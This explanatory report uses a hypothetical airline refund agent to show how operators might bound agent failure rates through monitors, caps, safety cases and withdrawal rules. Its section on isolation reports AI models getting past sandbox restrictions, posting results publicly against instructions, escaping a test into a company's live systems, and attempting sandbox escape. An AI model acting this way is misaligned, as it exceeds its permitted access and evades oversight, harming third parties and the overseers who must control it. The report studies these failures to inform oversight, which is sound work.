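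Clustered failures can make a short test badly misleading. Suppose the airline's agent never overpays on ordinary days, but once every 100 days on average, a corrupted fare table causes 1,000 overpayments. That is 1,000 failures in a million requests, or 1 in 1,000. A three-day test has a 97% chance of missing the bad day. If it does, the airline would see 30,000 clean requests and claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate.

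A backup agent helps only if it doesn't share the primary agent's fault. Of the 20 teams interviewed for the survey, 17 used closed models from commercial providers, and ten teams named models from Anthropic or OpenAI. If the airline's backup runs on the same provider's model, a bad update could disable both agents.

### Harm that doesn't pass through the check

In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which concerned an airline chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. A monitor on a refund tool would have had nothing to block, because the mistake was in what the chatbot said. Such a monitor would also have nothing to block when the hypothetical agent calls a $60 fee a government charge.

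An agent's actions can also bypass the checks, a common gap in the open-source projects that Dai and colleagues examined. The airline can close this gap for refunds by enforcing its rules in the payment service. For explanations, it could have ordinary code insert the fare rules into each reply, but the model could still add a misleading sentence.

### Whether isolation holds

Monitors and caps depend on the agent having no way to act except through the tools its operator has given it. Operators usually enforce this with a sandbox, but several incidents in 2026 showed that sandboxes can fail.

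OpenAI's account of long-running models describes a model that employees used under monitoring, with restricted access to outside systems and instructions to share its results only internally. Earlier models gave up when they met such restrictions, but this one kept trying for about an hour, got past them and posted its results on a public website. A sandbox's success in containing one model is therefore weak evidence that it will contain a more persistent one.

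OpenAI assumed that the agents taking a cybersecurity test in July were confined. Hundreds of them coordinated and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive called it the company's "most severe" incident to date. In September, a configuration error let another OpenAI model reach the internet during training.

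Organizations other than OpenAI were also affected. Anthropic investigated three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, and Meta and the UK AI Security Institute published reports in August. According to Pan and colleagues, agents in such evaluations have defeated their containment, or used connections left open to them, when testers had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards.

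We can't tell from these incidents how often the airline's agent would escape. In a cybersecurity test, an agent is told to attack computer systems, which a refund agent has no reason to do, and the airline wouldn't switch off its safeguards. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from incident reports because the reports don't include the number of runs without an incident. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, but that figure counts attempts, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

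The incidents show that an operator can't take isolation for granted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone shouldn't be relied on for highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models attack the containment to find weaknesses, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The airline could take the simpler precaution of keeping its payment credentials outside the agent's environment, so that an agent that escaped still couldn't pay anyone.

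Monitoring can shorten an incident that isolation fails to prevent. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident, knowing what had happened. The September incident was a better test because it was new. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

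At its normal pace, the airline's agent pays about 15 refunds, worth $5,250 in total, in 18 minutes. A faulty agent could pay refunds much faster, so the airline would still need its hourly limit of $40,000.

### How companies restrict agents in use

*Measuring Agents in Production* is the broadest field study of how companies supervise their agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use.

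| Practice | How common it was |
|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% of surveyed systems |
| The agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% of surveyed systems |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% of surveyed systems |
| A language model judges outputs | 52% of surveyed systems |
| Fixed rules check outputs | 42% of surveyed systems |
| The agent follows a predefined workflow | 16 of 20 interviewed teams |
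| The team has no set of test tasks with expected answers | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |

The teams also limit what their agents can access or change. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers. Some agents work in a copy of the system until their changes pass a set of checks, and others have the same permissions as the employee using them. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore without a fixed workflow, and that agent runs in a sandbox.

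On this evidence, companies manage to deploy agents mainly by restricting them. The restrictions probably prevent a lot of harm, but a count of steps doesn't measure how much. A short trace can still include a wrong refund, and the airline's six-step example would pass a ten-step limit. The survey also doesn't report how many errors human reviewers miss. In the experiment described earlier, people who had to approve every action missed about 40% of the actions that went too far.

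Feedback can also be slow. One interviewed team has an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval, and the team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money.

Two of the teams do something closer to what a bound requires. A language model scores each output, and experts review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample can reveal mistakes in outputs that the model scored highly. If the airline checked 100 randomly chosen requests a day and found no failures in 30 days, it could bound its failure rate at about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, as long as the reviewers caught every failure and the failures didn't cluster.

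The researchers advise against treating the survey's percentages as fixed estimates of industry practice. Participants were volunteers, often from the researchers' own networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Only 31 respondents answered the question about how they evaluate outputs. Companies have also adopted newer models since the survey.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that six industries in the UK use the method. A safety case helps the airline by putting every assumption in writing, where someone else can challenge it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that the argument must be defensible and applies only in a given context.

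Most discussion of safety cases in AI concerns the companies that build the largest models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly leaves out downstream developers, who build products on those models. The airline is a downstream developer, so it would have to write its own safety case without being able to inspect the model's training.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

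The guidelines call for dissenting views and senior approval, a list of remaining risks, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records and alerts that can pause a run automatically. Because the guidelines cover only training, they wouldn't justify a claim about a model in use. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before its release.

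Someone other than the developer also has to examine the case. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations that will study its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developers:

- Training did not reward subversion.
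- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence for these claims would be useful, but none of them sets a limit on how often a model fails. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

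Pan and colleagues fill in a similar document, called a reliability case, for the self-driving cars. It states the intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measurements, data source, monitoring and limits. Even this careful case supports conclusions only about whether failures are falling, because it doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

### A safety case for the airline's agent

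The airline could make this claim for the next three months:

*The probability that a request leads to a refund larger than the price paid less the fee is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Total refunds will not exceed $500,000 on any day.*

During the trial, staff approve each refund before the airline pays it. The case might rest on six assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence | Who checks it | What withdraws it |
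|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one the airline tested | A record of the model, settings, prompt, tools and fare rules | Operations staff, with an automatic hourly comparison | Any difference from the record |
| Test requests resemble live ones | 29,956 requests drawn at random from live traffic, with no overpayment | An auditor who draws the sample | A marked change in the share of group bookings or another listed type |
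| The grader catches overpayments | Accounting software recalculates refunds from the original sales records and finds every error planted in a test copy | Accountants who did not build the agent | One missed planted error |
| Failures don't cluster | Trials spread over several weeks, and a history of faults in shared systems | A statistician outside the project | Two overpayments with the same cause |
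| Every refund passes through the payment service | A list of everything that can move money, with a test for each route that fails if the check is off | The security team | A bank payment that is missing from the service's log |
| The agent can't change the cap or pay by another route | Isolation tests with the current model, and payment credentials stored elsewhere | Outside security testers | An unexplained connection or change to the running total |

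The two parts of the claim depend on different assumptions, and the daily cap needs only the last two. If the provider replaces the model with one of similar ability, the airline must withdraw the 1-in-10,000 limit at once but can keep the cap. If the new model is better at getting around restrictions, the airline must also repeat the isolation tests.

Withdrawing the claim has to change what the agent can do. The airline's software could remove pay_refund and let the agent go on answering questions while staff pay the refunds. At three minutes each, 1,200 refunds a day would take staff 60 hours. Without enough staff, the airline would be under pressure to ignore its rule, so it would need spare staff or a tested older version of the agent to fall back on.

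The case could still omit an important hazard, just as a specification can omit a rule. OpenAI addresses this by requesting dissents, in which people argue in advance that a plan will fail. The airline could pay someone to do the same, starting from customers' complaints instead of the existing table.

### Detecting that the limit no longer holds

The airline also needs a rule for withdrawing the claim when too many refunds turn out to be wrong. Suppose its accounting software recalculates every refund overnight, using sales records that aren't available when the refund is paid. If overpayments occur at the claimed limit, the software should find one a day on average. The airline decides to withdraw the claim if the software finds five or more in a day.

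| True average per day | Chance of five or more in a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 97% |

These figures assume independent failures. At the limit, the rule would cause a false alarm about once every nine months. It would almost certainly catch a tenfold increase on the first day, but a threefold increase would take five or six days to detect on average. The airline could detect smaller increases sooner by also counting overpayments over a week.

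Detection is much slower when identifying a failure requires human judgment. If an agent gives ten misleading explanations a day and staff review a random 1% of requests, the staff will see one every ten days on average. About 100 customers will receive a misleading explanation in that time.

A withdrawal rule also has to work under commercial pressure, and OpenAI's practice is some evidence that it can. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that teams alerted to likely violations of critical security boundaries are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In August the company paused some training for two weeks, despite significant costs and delays. OpenAI said many workloads involving Astra would stay paused until they met its new security requirements.

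OpenAI suspended internal access to its long-running model. Before restoring it, the company replayed a small set of past cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. It then reported no serious circumvention over several weeks of renewed use, but didn't say how many sessions that covered. The episode shows that a company can stop and restart a system in response to failures, but it doesn't establish how often the restored system fails.

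### What evidence would support a bound

An operator can show that failures have fallen with a fair comparison between two versions. A bound needs more at every stage:

| Evidence | Enough for a lower failure rate | Needed for a bound | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit declared before the trial | No limit, only the same measure for both versions | A maximum, its unit and its confidence, fixed in advance | None found for a deployed agent |
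| Sampling from live use | The same tasks for both versions | Random requests from the operating distribution | Two surveyed teams randomly check high-scoring outputs |
| Independent grading | The same grader for both versions | A grader who didn't build the agent and whose misses are known | OpenAI's outside assessors, who examine alignment and safeguards |
| Complete coverage of action paths | The same paths for both versions | Every path that can lead to the named failure | OpenAI's monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools |
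| Results after a model change | A new comparison | A new trial before the old limit applies to the new model | OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release |
| Working withdrawal rule | None | A trigger that has actually restricted or stopped the agent | OpenAI's pauses in 2026 |

No deployed agent appears to have public documentation of all six. OpenAI comes closest on several rows, but its examples concern different systems and stages of development, so they don't establish a bound for any one agent. It also hasn't declared a maximum failure rate that its monitoring could test. The teams in the production survey have agents doing ordinary work, but most of the teams don't have a set of test tasks. Companies rarely publish records of their agents' failures, so some may hold better evidence privately.

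Pan and colleagues trace this to a lack of data. No public collection of field records links each agent failure to the amount of use, the software version, the tools and the permissions at the time. Lists of incidents help engineers recognize causes, but engineers can't calculate a failure rate from them. The airline could collect such records itself, because it knows how many requests its agent handles and can recalculate every refund.

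### Whether people and ordinary software meet this standard

One could object that this standard is unfair, since airlines let employees pay refunds without a statistical limit on their errors, and most office software has no stated failure probability. Even for aircraft software, Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish the failure rates regulators ask for. If the airline waited for a bound before using an agent, it might keep a slower process that makes more mistakes.

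This is a good argument against requiring a bound for every use. Suppose staff overpay 1 refund in 200, or six a day, and the agent overpays 1 in 1,000, or about one a day. If both handled the same kinds of request and lost similar amounts per error, replacing staff with the agent would reduce the harm, and the airline could reasonably do so based on this comparison alone.

But companies often don't make that comparison. Only 39% of the surveyed systems had been compared with existing software or human work, and another 26% had no meaningful baseline, according to their developers. Among practitioners who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred agents. But their main reason for building them was productivity, and a faster process can still make more mistakes.

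Human errors also tend to be less concentrated. Fifty employees are unlikely to start misreading the same fare rule on the same morning, whereas a model update can change every copy of the agent at once. An employee's record stays relevant from month to month, while a new model may behave quite differently from the old one. Employees can share a mistake, for example after a bad training course, but such mistakes usually spread more slowly.

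Errors in ordinary software are concentrated in the same way, since one bug affects every user. But a proof that a small function is correct, such as the airline's refund formula, holds until someone changes the code or its inputs. Engineers have no such proof for the model's decision that a customer wanted to cancel.

How much evidence is reasonable also depends on the stakes. OpenAI defends releasing systems gradually because limited use reveals failures that tests miss. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches before he resigned, argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports. Both accept that tests can't establish how a model will behave in use, but they disagree about whether the resulting failures are tolerable.

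An airline can tolerate periodic overpayments of $60 under a daily cap, and can learn from them. But customers whose passport numbers are disclosed can't get their privacy back. Making fewer errors on average than human staff wouldn't justify giving the agent access to every passport number if one fault could disclose them all in an afternoon.
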